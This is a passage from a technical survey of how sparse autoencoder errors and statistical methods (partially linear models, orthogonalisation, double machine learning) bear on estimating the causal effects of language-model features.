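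The text used to train an SAE also affects what it fails to reconstruct. O'Neill, Jayasekara and Kirkby (2025), in *Resurrecting the Salmon*, trained SAEs on Gemma 2 activations from 195,000 medical questions and answers. On medical text, these SAEs explained 15–20% more variance than general-purpose ones, and their errors were less linearly predictable. This would be expected if general-purpose SAEs leave out medical features for lack of room. It also means that the share of variance an SAE leaves unexplained depends on the text it is applied to.

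*What is the functional role of SAE errors*, a preliminary write-up from an AI Safety Camp project, tests whether the model uses information in the error. It looks at sentences where Gemma 2 2B has to match a verb to a singular or plural subject. Copying in the error from a run with the other kind of subject pushed the model towards the other verb form, so the error seems to carry information about the prompt. A reader commented that restoring the error might also help a model because, without it, later layers receive an input unlike any they normally see. That could explain some of the benefit, but it doesn't easily explain a push towards one particular verb form. The project had not tested whether the linear or the nonlinear error was responsible.

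### One direction can dominate the score

Unexplained variance adds up squared errors over all directions, so directions with more variance count for more. Delisle and Tan (2026), in *Massive Activations Confound Sparse Autoencoders*, show that this can badly distort the score. Many language models produce a few enormous values, in a few coordinates and often at particular tokens such as the first. These massive activations help create attention sinks, tokens that attract a lot of attention whatever their meaning. They can also concentrate nearly all of a layer's variance in a single direction. In the middle layers of the ten models that Delisle and Tan examined, the direction of greatest variance, called the first principal component or PC1, held 70% to 99.9% of the variance.

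Let $w_1$ be PC1's share of the variance, and let $F$ stand for a fraction of variance unexplained. The total is a weighted average,

$$F_{\text{total}} = w_1 F_{\text{PC1}} + (1 - w_1) F_{\text{content}},$$

where "content" is their name for everything outside PC1. SAEs reconstruct PC1 almost perfectly, because an error there is so costly in training. Setting $F_{\text{PC1}}$ to zero gives

$$\frac{F_{\text{content}}}{F_{\text{total}}} \approx \frac{1}{1 - w_1}.$$

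Delisle and Tan call the right-hand side the dominance factor. In their GPT-2 SAEs, PC1 accounts for 97.0% of the variance, so the factor is $1/0.03 \approx 33$. The SAEs leave 0.4% of total variance unexplained, and multiplying by 33 gives about 13% of the content variance, close to the 14–15% Delisle and Tan measured.

Qwen-2.5-7B is the most extreme case. Its SAEs explain 99.96% of total variance but leave 33.0% of the content variance (the variance outside PC1) unexplained. The unexplained share is about 890 times larger for content variance than for total variance (825 times using the rounded figures), so PC1 holds $1 - 1/890 \approx 99.89\%$ of total variance. A method that reproduced only PC1 would therefore score 99.89%, 0.07 percentage points below the SAEs.

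Massive activations also distort judgements about which features matter. A standard way to rank features is to set each one to zero in the reconstruction and record how much worse the model predicts text. Delisle and Tan trained several SAEs on each model from different random starting points, and checked whether the 50 top-ranked features had a close match in another run. In the most affected models, these features recurred much less often than others, although important features might be expected to recur more often.

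| Model | PC1's share of variance | Dominance factor | Top 50 features that recur |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen-2.5-7B | 99.9% | about 890 | 6% |
| GPT-2 | 97.0% | 33 | 5.5% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 96.9% | 32 | 56% |
| Pythia-1.4B | 96.4% | 28 | 10% |
| Gemma-2-2B | 78.1% | 4.6 | 80.5% |
| Gemma-2-9B | 70.0% | 3.3 | 90% |

This happens because an SAE can build PC1 in many equally good ways. In two dimensions, let PC1 be the direction (1, 0). One feature pointing that way can reproduce it. Two features pointing along (0.6, 0.8) and (0.6, −0.8), each with strength 0.83, can also reproduce it because their sideways parts cancel. Deleting one of the two leaves (0.5, −0.67) or (0.5, 0.67), so half of PC1 is lost and a large sideways error appears. The deleted feature then looks very important, although another training run might not contain it. Delisle and Tan confirmed that cancellation is the main issue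 in four models. Removing only a top-ranked feature's sideways part, while keeping its contribution to PC1, caused 88% to 100% of the average damage from removing the whole feature.

The SAEs in this experiment limit how many features are active, but not how strongly they activate. Two oblique features need a combined strength of 1.67 to do what one aligned feature does with a strength of 1, so a penalty on strength should favour the aligned feature. In GPT-2, adding such a penalty raised the recurrence of the top 50 features from 6.4% to 94.9%, with almost no change in reconstruction error. Two dictionaries can therefore have nearly the same unexplained variance even when only one gives a reproducible list of important features.

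The paper's main remedy is to subtract PC1 from the activations, train the SAE on the rest, and then add PC1 back. In the affected models, this raised the recurrence of the top features from 4–39.5% to 73–99.5%. Content error fell in every model tested. In Qwen it fell by 33.9%, but more than a fifth of the content variance remained unexplained. For an already-trained SAE, leaving the few features that partly align with PC1 out of the ranking improves recurrence nearly as much.

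The distortion is small or absent in many cases. In Pythia-1.4B it disappears at the final layer, where PC1 holds only 11% of the variance. Ignoring the first token reduces PC1's share from 97% to 3% in Llama-3.1-8B, but in Qwen-2.5-7B the share remains 99.7%. Many published SAEs were also trained on normalised or filtered activations. The ratio of content error to total error is only 1.02 to 1.05 in the typical Gemma Scope, Llama Scope or OpenAI GPT-2 dictionary. It is 2.1 in Gemma Scope 2 and 98.8 in Qwen Scope, although excluding activations with extreme lengths lowers the Qwen Scope ratio to about 1.03. Engels and colleagues used Gemma Scope and Llama Scope and skipped the first 200 tokens of each text, so massive activations probably had little influence on their results.

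Leaving PC1 out of the score is also a judgment call, because the model's attention sinks depend on that direction and a reconstruction that lost it would do serious damage. Reporting the error along PC1 separately from the error in the other directions avoids deciding which matters more.

### Equal errors can preserve different signals

Removing a dominant direction doesn't solve the general problem, because two SAEs can make errors of the same size but lose different information. Deshpande (2026), in *Decoder-Preserving Sparse Autoencoders*, proves this with an example of two inputs, whose activations are (1, 0) and (0, 1). Each coordinate is a signal that someone might want to read. Reconstruction A returns 1.5 instead of 1 in the first coordinate and is otherwise perfect, while reconstruction B makes the same mistake in the second coordinate. Both have a total squared error of 0.25 and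 the same sparsity, with one active feature per input.

A and B can be compared by fitting a linear readout to each version of the activations with ridge regression, which penalises large weights. With the penalty in the paper's example, the readout recovers a fraction $s^2/(s^2 + 1)$ of the signal from a coordinate of size $s$. This fraction is 0.5 for the original coordinate and $2.25/3.25 \approx 0.69$ for the distorted one. A therefore changes only the readout of the first signal, and B changes only the readout of the second. A researcher who cared about only one of the signals would clearly prefer one version, but both have the same unexplained variance and sparsity.

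The formula also shows that squared error and damage to readouts weight directions differently. If one direction has variance 100 and another has variance 1, dropping the first adds 100 times as much squared error as dropping the second. The damage to readouts (the square of the fraction above) is 0.98 for the first and 0.25 for the second, a ratio of only about 4, because extra variance adds little once a signal is strong enough to read.

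Deshpande then trained SAEs on layer 8 of GPT-2 small with an extra penalty for differences between the predictions of a readout fitted to the reconstruction and one fitted to the original activations. In three pairs of runs, the penalty reduced the average distortion of readouts by 10.6% to 11.4% and left reconstruction error almost unchanged. About two thirds of randomly chosen readouts improved, while 9–10% got worse.

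The improvement also didn't carry over to every other use of an SAE. When the model had to complete a sentence with the right one of two names, its accuracy was 0.9 to 2.4 percentage points lower with the new SAEs' reconstructions than with ordinary ones, even though the new SAEs did no worse on general text. A readout refitted to the reconstruction can adapt to its distortions, but the model's later layers can't because their weights are fixed. In a single comparison on another model, Pythia-160M, probes limited to a few SAE features also did slightly worse with the new SAEs. The experiments are limited, mostly to one layer of a small model, but the proof doesn't depend on them.

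### Does the error encode combinations of features?

Claflin (2026), in *Feature Integration Spaces*, proposes that the same activations encode both which concepts are present and how they combine. For example, "surprise" suggests joy when combined with "birthday" but anxiety when combined with "diagnosis". On this account, a standard SAE captures the concepts but leaves much of the information about their combinations in its error. If this is right, the error depends on products of features, which cannot be determined from any single feature's strength.

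To test the idea, Claflin added a second model that predicts the error from the SAE's feature strengths $z_i$. It has a linear part and a part for pairs of features, of the form

$$\sum_i w_i z_i + \sum_{i<j} (v_i \odot v_j)\, z_i z_j,$$

where $w_i$ and $v_i$ are learned vectors and $\odot$ multiplies them entry by entry. A further small network translates the result for the pairs into a correction to the activation. On layer 16 of OpenLLaMA-3B, adding this to a finished SAE reduced reconstruction error by 23%. Training both together reduced it by 41.3% compared with an ordinary SAE, and reduced the change in the model's predictions by 51.6%.

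Most of the improvement came from the linear part, which fits the hypothesis poorly. In the jointly trained model, the linear part alone reduced the change in predictions by 50.9%, the pairwise part alone by 8.6%, and the two together by 51.9%, so adding the pairs to the linear part gained about one percentage point. An SAE's decoder already computes a weighted sum of feature strengths. If the extra linear part receives the same strengths, adding it is equivalent to changing the decoder's weights, and it cannot represent combinations. The linear part may therefore have helped because the baseline SAE was not as good as it could have been.

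The direct evidence for combinations is weaker. Claflin trained another SAE inside the second model and searched its 7,500 features for one that responded to both the formality and the emotion of a text. Changing the strength of that feature affected formal and casual words differently depending on how emotional they were, with a p-value of 0.027. Two comparison features showed no such pattern, but Claflin had picked the feature from thousands and tested it on short word lists. The new features were also hard to interpret, since the texts that activated them most tended to involve words like "that" or closing brackets. The comparison of predictions used Gurnee's original random baseline, which Lee and Heimersheim had already shown to be too weak. This affects the claim that the errors were pathological more than the size of the reduction.

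The error may well contain interactions between features. The results from one layer of one model suggest that these interactions are a small part of it, or at least that products of pairs of SAE features are a poor way to find them.

### What unexplained variance says about a particular claim

Unexplained variance is useful for comparing two SAEs of the same kind on the same activations and text. Because it is an average, it doesn't show where the error lies, which we need to know to judge a claim about one feature or behaviour. If activations have 768 independent coordinates of equal variance, an SAE that explains 99% of the variance could copy 761 of them perfectly and lose the other seven. A "dangerous request" signal among those seven would be missing from the reconstruction. An SAE could lose even more directions when one direction dominates. If the first principal component holds 97%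 of the variance and the other 767 directions share the rest equally, as in a simplified version of GPT-2, an SAE could lose about 100 directions while leaving only 0.4% of the variance unexplained.

A high figure doesn't refute a claim either, since an SAE could leave 40% of the variance unexplained and lose nothing that affects refusal.

Training offers some protection against omitted-variable bias. If the decoder minimises squared error given the strengths $z_i$ from the encoder, with no other constraint, then $e$ averages zero and is uncorrelated with every $z_i$ over the training text, just as the residuals of a regression are uncorrelated with its inputs. Otherwise, adjusting the decoder would reduce the error further. If the output depended linearly on the features and the error, leaving out $e$ would then not bias the slope for a feature. The lack of correlation is compatible with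 the finding that $e$ is partly predictable from $h$, since $h$ includes $e$ as well as the features.

But this protection applies to the training text as a whole, and researchers usually study a narrow set of prompts. A strong positive correlation between a feature and the error on harmful requests, which may be 1% of the text, can be offset by a slight negative correlation on the other 99%. The protection also covers only linear relationships, and the later layers of a network are not linear. Many SAEs meet the condition only approximately, because their training penalises feature strengths or fixes the length of the decoder's directions.

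A better check is to measure the error in the quantity the claim is about, on the prompts the claim covers. For a probe with weights $v$, this means comparing $v \cdot e$ with $v \cdot h$, which is essentially what Tiwari and colleagues did for their cheating probe. For an effect on the output, one can replace $v$ with $g$, the gradient of the output with respect to the activation, and regress $g \cdot e$ on the feature. The slope is the bias term $\gamma\delta$ from the omitted-variable formula, as long as the errors are small enough for the gradient to predict their effect.

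## Partially linear models: an interpretable part plus an unrestricted part

The omitted-variable formula assumes that the remainder affects the output linearly, which is a poor assumption when the remainder passes through the later layers of a neural network. A partially linear model keeps the effect of the feature of interest linear but lets everything else affect the output through a function of any shape.

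### What the model assumes

The model is

$$Y = \theta D + g(X) + \varepsilon,$$

where $Y$ is the output, $D$ the feature of interest, $X$ a set of control variables, $g$ an unknown function and $\varepsilon$ noise. The target is $\theta$, and $g$ is a nuisance. As Ahrens, Hansen and colleagues explain in *Model Averaging and Double Machine Learning* (2024), the noise must be uncorrelated with $D$, on average, among cases with the same $X$. The feature must also still vary among those cases, a condition that statisticians call overlap. Together these conditions identify $\theta$, which means that only one value is compatible with unlimited data.

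To see why, let $m(X)$ be the average of $D$ among cases with the same $X$, and $\ell(X)$ the average of $Y$ among them. We can take the noise to average zero at each $X$, since $g$ can absorb any other average. Averaging both sides of the model then gives $\ell(X) = \theta m(X) + g(X)$, and subtracting this from the model removes $g$:

$$Y - \ell(X) = \theta\,(D - m(X)) + \varepsilon.$$

Multiplying by $D - m(X)$ and averaging over all cases gives

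$$\theta = \frac{E[(Y - \ell(X))(D - m(X))]}{E[(D - m(X))^2]}.$$

This is the residual-on-residual regression from the Frisch-Waugh-Lovell theorem, with unrestricted predictions from $X$ in place of straight lines.

The difference matters whenever the feature and the remainder have a curved relationship. Let $X$ be normally distributed with mean 0 and variance 1, let $D = X^2 + V$, where $V$ is independent of $X$ and also has variance 1, and let $Y = D + X^2$. The true effect of $D$ is 1. But $D$ and $X$ are uncorrelated, because positive and negative values of $X$ have the same square, so adding $X$ to an ordinary regression of $Y$ on $D$ leaves the slope on $D$ at 5/3. In the partially linear model, $m(X) = X^2$, the residuals of $D$ and $Y$ given $X$ both equal $V$, and the slope is 1.

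In a network, $D$ is the strength of a named feature on a given prompt. $X$ is whatever the researcher records about the rest of the state at the feature's layer, such as the strengths of other features, the reconstruction error $e$, or a summary of both. The function $g$ is the combined effect of $X$ on the output through all later layers. The model suits a black-box remainder because nobody has to interpret $X$ or $g$. In the running example, $X$ is $U$ and $g(U) = 0.5U$. The network has no randomness, so $\varepsilon$ contains only the influence of what $X$ leaves out.

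Choosing $X$ still takes judgment. Using the whole activation would leave no overlap, because it determines $D$, and quantities from later layers may carry part of the feature's effect.

### How a flexible remainder absorbs the interpretable part

The partially linear model keeps $D$ out of $g$. Many models that combine a readable part with a neural network don't, because they give the network every available input. Writing $N(D, X)$ for the network's part of the prediction, we have

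$$\theta D + N(D, X) = (\theta - c)\,D + \big[N(D, X) + cD\big]$$

for every number $c$. All these splits make the same predictions and have the same training loss, so the data cannot favour one over another. *LiD-GLM* (2026), which adds a neural correction to a standard regression model, notes that the nonlinear part can either absorb the linear effects or cancel them. Claflin's model of SAE errors has a similar ambiguity between the SAE's decoder and the extra linear part.

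Cohrs, Varando and colleagues (2024), in *Causal hybrid modeling with double machine learning*, show that training an interpretable parameter together with a neural network can give a badly wrong estimate. They model the carbon dioxide that an ecosystem releases. The release grows by a factor $Q_{10}$ for every 10 degrees of warming, and a neural network supplies the base rate. Taking logarithms turns this into a partially linear model with $\theta = \log Q_{10}$. The researchers simulated data with a true $Q_{10}$ of 1.5 and trained the network and $Q_{10}$ together. When the network's inputs included temperature, the estimates averaged between 2.1 and 2.3, and their spread hardly narrowed with more data. The estimates converged on 1.5 when the researchers left temperature out of the inputs.

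In the first case, any positive $Q_{10}$ would have fitted the data equally well, but the estimates fell in a limited range that depended on the starting value, the network's built-in tendencies and the first steps of training. Cohrs and colleagues warn that this can look like a genuine measurement. The same thing happened with real measurements from a site in Austria. The mean estimate over 100 random seeds was 2.8 when the network's inputs included temperature and about 1.3 when they did not. A residual-on-residual method gave 1.41, in line with earlier published work. Rough agreement between training runs is weak evidence that a coefficient is meaningful.

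Leaving $D$ out of the network's inputs solves the problem only if the other inputs don't reveal $D$. A network that receives the full activation can recompute an SAE feature from it and still absorb the feature's effect. Another option is to choose the split that makes the network's part as small as possible. *Sharpness-Aware Hybrid Model Learning for Architecture-Agnostic Parameter Estimation* (2026) reviews this and other approaches for hybrids of scientific models and neural networks.

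### Post-hoc orthogonalisation

A semi-structured network adds a linear model of some named features to a deep network, which may receive the same features along with other data such as images. In *A New PHO-rmula for Improved Performance of Semi-Structured Networks*, Rügamer (2023) separates the contributions of the two parts after training. An earlier method did this at each training step, by removing everything linear in the named features from the deep network's output for that batch of data. If a batch had fewer examples than there were named features, this removed the deep network's whole contribution.

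Post-hoc orthogonalisation leaves training alone. Suppose that training has produced the prediction $\hat\beta D + \hat N$, where all variables have mean zero and $\hat N$ is the deep network's output. One then regresses $\hat N$ on $D$ across the dataset, which gives a slope $a$. Finally, one adds $a$ to the coefficient and subtracts $aD$ from the network's part. The predictions stay exactly the same, and what is left of the network's part is uncorrelated with $D$. The corrected coefficient is

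$$\tilde\beta = \hat\beta + \frac{\mathrm{Cov}(D, \hat N)}{\mathrm{Var}(D)} = \frac{\mathrm{Cov}(D,\ \hat\beta D + \hat N)}{\mathrm{Var}(D)}.$$

The right-hand side is the slope from regressing the model's whole output on $D$, so it doesn't depend on how training divided that output. It is also the coefficient that minimizes the mean square of the network's part.

Rügamer tested the method on simulated data with 1, 3 or 10 named features, whose true coefficients ranged from −2.5 to 2.5. Without a correction, the typical error in the coefficients was usually above 1.5, about as large as the coefficients. Both orthogonalisation methods performed well, although the one that works during training sometimes failed to converge properly. That method also predicted poorly on the Airfoil benchmark, where its average squared error was over 110, barely better than a model with no deep network, while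 post-hoc orthogonalisation had errors of 14 or less.

A network can absorb more of the effect of some features than of others. In a model of US flight delays, the correction changed the estimated effects of most variables only slightly, but it showed much larger effects for scheduled departure and arrival times. An analyst with only the uncorrected model would have had no warning of which effects to distrust.

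*A Functional Extension of Semi-Structured Networks* (Rügamer, Liew and colleagues, 2024) extended the method to data in the form of curves. It used readings from body sensors to predict the turning forces on people's joints as they walked. The interpretable part was a map of weights showing how a sensor reading at one moment in the stride affects the force at another. A standard deep network ran alongside it and received the same readings.

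Before the correction, the maps for a motion sensor on the shank were essentially blank, because the deep network had captured almost all of the linear relationship. The correction revealed clear patterns, such as a higher reading early in the stride being associated with a lower value of one hip force during the first half. The blank maps came from the most accurate model tested, which had an average score of 0.955 (1 is perfect), compared with 0.923 for the deep network alone and 0.872 for the interpretable part alone. The model predicted well even though its maps wrongly suggested that the sensor had no linear effect.

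### Why the two methods give 1.3 and 1

In the running example, $D$ and $U$ have variance 1 and correlation 0.6, and $Y = D + 0.5U$. Suppose $D$ is the only named feature and the deep network receives both $D$ and $U$. Training might produce a coefficient of 0 and a network part of $D + 0.5U$, or a coefficient of 3 and a network part of $-2D + 0.5U$. The network part has a slope on $D$ of 1.3 in the first case and −1.7 in the second. Post-hoc orthogonalisation adds this slope to the coefficient, so it returns 1.3 both times. This is the slope of the short regression, which leaves out $U$, whereas the partially linear model returns 1.

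| | Post-hoc orthogonalisation | Partially linear model |
|---|---|---|
| Coefficient on $D$ | 1.3 | 1 |
| Unrestricted part | $0.5U - 0.3D$ | $0.5U$ |
| Correlation between $D$ and the unrestricted part | 0 | 0.6 |
| Coefficient if $D$ and $U$ had correlation −0.6 | 0.7 | 1 |

Both numbers are well defined. Post-hoc orthogonalisation assigns to $D$ everything in the output that varies linearly with $D$, including the part that comes from $U$. This is useful for dividing up the output's variance, because the variances of the two parts, 1.69 and 0.16, add up to the total of 1.85. The interpretable part therefore accounts for 91%. The partially linear model doesn't allow this division, because 0.6 of the variance comes from the correlation between its two parts. But its coefficient is the one that predicts how the output changes when a researcher raises $D$ and leaves $U$ alone.

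The two methods disagree because only the deep network receives $U$. If $U$ were also a named feature, post-hoc orthogonalisation would regress the output on both features and return 1 and 0.5. *findr* (2026), a credit-risk model, is safer in this respect because it gives the same variables to its linear and neural parts and assigns all linear effects to the linear part. In an interpretability study, the problem is the inputs that nobody has named, so an orthogonalised coefficient can still contain the full omitted-variable bias. Rügamer's simulations would not have revealed this bias, because Rügamer drew every feature from a standard normal distribution and mentioned no correlation between features.

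### A two-piece model with a safeguard

Sani, Nabi and colleagues (2020), in *A Semiparametric Approach to Interpretable Machine Learning*, build a predictor around the same idea as the partially linear model. They divide the inputs into a few interpretable features and many uninterpretable ones, and write

$$Y = h(X_{\text{int}}; \psi) + r(\gamma^\top X_{\text{unint}}) + \varepsilon.$$

Here $h$ is a simple function, such as a weighted sum with weights $\psi$, and $r$ is unrestricted. The matrix $\gamma$ first compresses the uninterpretable features into a few numbers, because an unrestricted function of many variables is very hard to estimate. This adds an assumption to the plain partially linear model. For a language model, the assumption would be that the remainder affects the output through only a few directions.

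Their estimator is doubly robust, which means that it can tolerate a wrong model of the remainder if another model is right. In the simplest case, let $\tilde m$ be the analyst's model of how $D$ depends on $X$, and $\tilde g$ the model of how $X$ affects the output. The estimate is the value of $\theta$ for which $(D - \tilde m(X))(Y - \theta D - \tilde g(X))$ averages zero. At the true $\theta$, the average is

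$$E\big[(m(X) - \tilde m(X))\,(g(X) - \tilde g(X))\big],$$

which vanishes if either model is correct. In the running example, the correct models are $0.6U$ and $0.5U$. Setting both to zero gives an estimate of 1.3, but getting either one right and leaving the other at zero gives exactly 1.

Double robustness does not extend to the interpretable part, $h$. Sani and colleagues prove it only when $h$ has the right form. If $h$ is linear but the feature acts through a curve or a threshold, a good model of the remainder won't correct the error.

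They compared the method with linear regression and a generalized additive model, which fits a separate smooth curve to each input, in eight simulated settings. The two-piece model predicted best in seven. Its advantage was large when the two groups of features were independent (a typical error of 1.7 against 6.1 and 5.0 in one setting) and often slight when they were not. But when the groups are independent, leaving out the uninterpretable features would not have biased the coefficients, so these settings are not a hard test of an effect claim. The measure of how well the method recovered $\psi$ is also too lenient to support such a claim. It ignores the overall scale and sign of the estimated weights, so the true weights multiplied by 10 or by −1 would get a perfect score.

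They also predicted how many hours heart surgery patients would spend in intensive care. The interpretable part contained nine features from a risk score that doctors already use, and the unrestricted part contained ten others, such as blood transfusions and kidney function. On held-out patients, the typical error was 53.7 hours, compared with 54.6 for a random forest and 55.9 for linear regression. Most of the coefficients were close to those from linear regression, but the one for high blood pressure changed from −1.9 hours to +1.8. The paper gives no margins of error for the coefficients, and both values are small compared with the coefficient for an emergency operation, which is 12 hours or more, so the change of sign may be noise.

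### Keeping coefficients readable when features interact

In all the models so far, one unit of $D$ adds the same amount to the output whatever else is going on. Xu, Negri and Roth (2025), in *NIMO*, relax this while keeping one readable coefficient per feature. They rescale each input to have mean 0 and variance 1, and use the model

$$f(x) = \beta_0 + \sum_j \beta_j x_j \big(1 + g_j(x_{-j})\big), \qquad g_j(0) = 0,$$

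where $x_{-j}$ stands for all the features except feature $j$. A neural network supplies the corrections $g_j$, so the other features can strengthen, weaken or reverse the effect of feature $j$.

The two restrictions on $g_j$ solve the identification problem. Setting every feature except $j$ to its mean of zero leaves $f = \beta_0 + \beta_j x_j$. So $\beta_j$ is the effect of raising feature $j$ by one unit when all the others are average, and the network cannot absorb it. However, the model cannot represent a feature's interaction with itself, such as $x_j^2$, unless someone adds that term by hand.

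Away from the average point, the adjusted coefficient $\beta_j(1 + g_j)$ is easy to misread. The paper's toy example is

$$y = 3x_1\big(1 + \tanh(10x_2)\big) - 3x_2\big(1 + \sin(-2x_1)\big),$$

plus noise. At $x_1 = 0$ and $x_2 = 1$, the adjusted coefficient of $x_1$ is about 6. But $x_1$ also appears in the correction to $x_2$, which contributes another 6, so a small increase in $x_1$ raises $y$ at a rate of 12. Only $\beta_1 = 3$ can be read directly as an effect, and only when $x_2$ is zero.

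With 200 training examples, NIMO had a squared error of 0.17 on this problem, against 0.45 for an ordinary neural network and 19.0 for the lasso, a linear regression that tends to set many coefficients to zero. On a problem with 50 features, the errors were 0.33, 13.7 and 13.1 respectively. The simulated data had the form that NIMO assumes, which partly explains these margins. On a real dataset about diabetes, Xu and colleagues found that NIMO was no more accurate than the lasso.

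NIMO also has no remainder, since every input is a named feature. Using it on a network would require a list of features that includes everything important. The reference point would be awkward too, because most SAE features are inactive on any given prompt and no real prompt has them all at their average strength.

### What θ means when the effect varies

A partially linear model may be wrong about the constant effect. Suppose that the effect depends on the remainder, so that $Y = \theta(X)D + g(X) + \varepsilon$. Averaging at fixed $X$ and subtracting, as before, gives $Y - \ell(X) = \theta(X)(D - m(X)) + \varepsilon$. The residual-on-residual regression then returns

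$$\theta^* = \frac{E[\theta(X)\,\mathrm{Var}(D \mid X)]}{E[\mathrm{Var}(D \mid X)]}.$$

Each state of the remainder gets a weight proportional to the feature's variance in that state. The $p(1-p)$ weights from the earlier regression on groups of prompts are the special case in which the feature is either on or off. *Factor-Augmented Panel Regressions and Variance-Weighted Treatment Effects* (2026) gives the same result without requiring the feature to be on or off.

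The average has no negative weights, so $\theta^*$ is positive if the feature raises the output in every state of the remainder. Ahrens, Hansen and colleagues consider this a major advantage over ordinary linear regression, which guarantees it only under strong assumptions. According to *Contamination Bias in Linear Regressions* (2021), for a single on-or-off treatment, this average can also be estimated more precisely than any other weighted average.

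But $\theta^*$ can be far from the typical effect. Suppose that on 90% of prompts the feature has a variance of 0.05 and an effect of −1, and on the other 10% it has a variance of 2 and an effect of +1. The average effect over all prompts is −0.8, but

$$\theta^* = \frac{0.9 \times 0.05 \times (-1) + 0.1 \times 2 \times 1}{0.9 \times 0.05 + 0.1 \times 2} \approx 0.63.$$

SAE features are prone to this because each one typically varies a lot on a few kinds of text and hardly at all on the rest.

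The weights also make it risky to rank features by their coefficients, a concern raised in *Does Regression Produce Representative Causal Rankings?* (2024). For example, suppose two features each have an effect of 2 on one half of the prompts and 0 on the other half, so that they each have an average effect of 1. If 95% of the first feature's variation is in the half where it has an effect, but only 5% of the second feature's is, their coefficients are 1.9 and 0.1.

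The effect may also depend on the level of $D$ itself. In that case, Kolesár and Plagborg-Møller (2024) show in *Dynamic Causal Effects in a Nonlinear World*, the coefficient is a weighted average of the slopes at different levels of the feature, with the most weight near the level that $X$ predicts. For example, if a feature's strength is always either 0 or 10, and the output jumps by 4 when the strength passes 8, the coefficient is 4/10 = 0.4 per unit. This is the correct average effect per unit of switching the feature fully on, but steering it from 0 to 1 would not change the output.

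All these averages rely on a correct model of how $D$ depends on $X$. If that model is wrong, some of the weights can be negative. Suppose $X$ is 0, 1 or 2 with equal probability, a feature is on for 10%, 90% and 95% of the prompts in these groups, and its effects on the output are 1, 1 and 10. An analyst who controls for $X$ with a straight line predicts frequencies of 22.5%, 65% and 107.5%. The weight on each group is proportional to the true frequency times one minus the predicted frequency, so the last group has a negative weight. Even if $X$ has no effect of its own on the output, the estimated coefficient is −1.0, although the feature raises the output in every group. Using the true frequencies instead of the predicted ones gives a coefficient of 2.9, and the plain average of the effects is 4.

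This weakens double robustness. A correct model of either $D$ or the outcome without the feature is enough when the effect is constant, but Kolesár and Plagborg-Møller show that when the effect varies, only a correct model of $D$ guarantees nonnegative weights. In the example, the analyst's model of the outcome without the feature was right, and the estimate still had the wrong sign. Kolesár and Plagborg-Møller recommend checking both the choice of controls and whether the estimate changes when the analyst controls for $X$ in a different functional form.

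*Contamination Bias in Linear Regressions* proves that when one regression estimates the effects of many features, each coefficient generally includes a weighted sum of the other features' effects, with weights that average zero. This sum is zero if those effects are constant, but otherwise a feature with no effect can get a nonzero coefficient. Estimating one feature at a time, with the others in $X$ and no restriction on how $D$ depends on them, avoids this but leaves less variation in $D$ from which to estimate its effect.

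*Demystifying and avoiding the OLS "weighting problem"* (2024) argues that researchers should model the varying effect instead of interpreting the weighted average. They can estimate $\theta(X)$ as a function, or estimate its plain average over all cases using the method in *Semiparametrically efficient estimation of the average linear regression function* (2018). In the example with two kinds of prompts, either approach would reveal the negative effect on 90% of them. But the plain average gives full weight to prompts on which the feature barely varies, where recorded activations contain little information about its effect. Where the feature never varies, they contain none, and a researcher would have to change the feature directly to learn what it does.

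## Orthogonal estimation: making errors in the remainder matter less

The formula for $\theta$ in a partially linear model uses two unknown functions: $m(X)$, the average strength of the feature given the recorded remainder, and $\ell(X)$, the average output given that remainder. An analyst has to estimate both from a finite number of prompts, usually with machine learning, so both estimates will be somewhat wrong. Double/debiased machine learning (DML) keeps most of that error out of the estimate of $\theta$ by combining a Neyman orthogonal estimating equation with a way of splitting the data called cross-fitting.

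### Three meanings of "orthogonal"

Interpretability researchers usually call two features orthogonal when their directions in activation space are perpendicular, so that $d_1 \cdot d_2 = 0$. Statisticians often use the word for two uncorrelated variables. Neyman orthogonality, as defined earlier, means that nuisance errors have no first-order effect on an estimating equation. The post-hoc orthogonalisation of semi-structured networks only made two variables uncorrelated, so it could still return 1.3 when the true effect was 1.

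None of these properties implies another in general. Suppose two features have perpendicular directions, (1, 0) and (0, 1). Their strengths $D$ and $U$ can still have a correlation of 0.6, as in the running example. An analyst who then subtracts an imperfect estimate of $U$'s effect will get a biased slope for $D$. Conversely, two features can have independent strengths even if their directions are only 53 degrees apart, as (1, 0) and (0.6, 0.8) are.

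Uncorrelated variables don't guarantee Neyman orthogonality either. In the earlier example with $D = X^2 + V$, $D$ and $X$ are uncorrelated, yet any error in the estimated effect of $X^2$ directly changes the coefficient on $D$. An estimating equation can also be Neyman orthogonal when the directions are far from perpendicular and the variables are strongly correlated, as the residual-on-residual regression shows.

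### Testing an estimating equation

A score is a function $\psi(W; \theta, \eta)$ of one data point $W$, a candidate value $\theta$ of the target and a candidate nuisance $\eta$. Its average is zero when both candidates are correct. To estimate the target, the analyst plugs in an estimated nuisance and finds the $\theta$ that makes the average score in the data zero. One target usually has several scores, which agree when the nuisance is exact but respond differently to errors in it.

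To test a score for Neyman orthogonality, one holds $\theta$ at its true value $\theta_0$, moves the nuisance slightly away from the truth $\eta_0$ towards another candidate $\eta$, and checks whether the average changes:

$$\left.\frac{d}{dr}\,E\big[\psi(W; \theta_0, \eta_0 + r(\eta - \eta_0))\big]\right|_{r=0} = 0 \quad \text{for every } \eta.$$

This is the same condition as the earlier one on $\theta(\eta)$, provided the average score changes with $\theta$. If changing $\eta$ doesn't change the average score, it doesn't change the solution for $\theta$.

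The most obvious score for the partially linear model subtracts the estimated effect of the remainder from the output and regresses the result on the feature:

$$\psi_{\text{plain}} = (Y - \theta D - g(X))\,D.$$

Let $\Delta_g$ be the error in the estimate of $g$. The derivative is then

$$-E[\Delta_g(X)\,D] = -E[\Delta_g(X)\,m(X)],$$

which is generally not zero when the feature is related to the remainder. As Ahrens and colleagues observe, the error in $g$ behaves much like an omitted variable.

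The residual-on-residual regression solves a different score,

$$\psi_{\text{res}} = \big[Y - \ell(X) - \theta(D - m(X))\big]\,(D - m(X)).$$

It has two nuisance functions, with errors $\Delta_\ell$ and $\Delta_m$, and its derivative is

$$-E[\Delta_\ell\,(D - m)] - E[\Delta_m\,(Y - \ell)] + 2\theta_0\,E[\Delta_m\,(D - m)].$$

Each term multiplies a function of $X$ by a residual that averages zero at every value of $X$. All three terms are therefore zero, whatever the errors are, so the score passes the test.

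### How much error remains

The derivative describes only very small errors, but for this score we can work out the effect of errors of any size. Write $V = D - m(X)$ for the true residual of the feature. With estimated nuisances, the feature's residual becomes $V - \Delta_m$ and the output's becomes $\theta V + \varepsilon - \Delta_\ell$. Multiplying these out and averaging gives, with unlimited data for the final regression,

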